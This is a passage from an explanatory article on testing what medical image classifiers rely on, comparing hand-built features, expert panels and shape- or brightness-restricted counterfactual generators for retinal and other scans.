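The edits also do not show that the classifier relies on shape, because a shape-only generator will always explain a prediction in terms of shape, whether the classifier uses shape, brightness or both. Arudkar and colleagues trained a second generator that could change only the brightness of voxels, and it changed the classifier's answer in at least 98.5% of cases. Its edits altered the average voxel about 15 times less than the shape edits did. The two generators changed similar regions, which supports the locations identified by the explanation. Arudkar and colleagues acknowledge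 that their tests do not prove how the network works internally.

### Choosing between the routes

Hand-built features give the most convincing test of a rule, because researchers can measure how much of a network's performance the features retain. They work best when a few numbers can summarise the change, as with the colour around the fovea. Someone also has to notice the change before they can build features to measure it.

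An expert panel can consider a wider range of changes, including ones that nobody knows how to measure yet, and can recognise confounders that image analysis would miss. For example, a colour average that tracked eyeliner would have looked like a successful rule for low haemoglobin. But agreement among the panel doesn't show that an explanation is right, so its explanations still need follow-up on new images, as Delavari and colleagues did.

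Edits designed to be readable do not depend on anyone noticing a faint change, but they can contain only the kinds of change the designer allowed. If Narayanaswamy and colleagues had restricted their generator to changes of shape, it could not have brightened the fovea. It might instead have pushed dark pixels outwards, which would have looked like a change in anatomy. This makes the restriction risky when the sign of disease is unknown. In some types of scan, unrestricted edits can be measured too. OCT scans, for example, show the layers of the retina. *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning* describes a generator that ages these scans, and the generator's changes to several layers agree with published findings.

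Researchers could use these approaches in sequence, starting with an unrestricted generator to learn what kind of change occurs, then having a panel look for confounders, and then building a restricted generator or a set of measurements for the changes that remain. They should fix the final rule before testing it, and test it on patients whose data were not used in the earlier steps.
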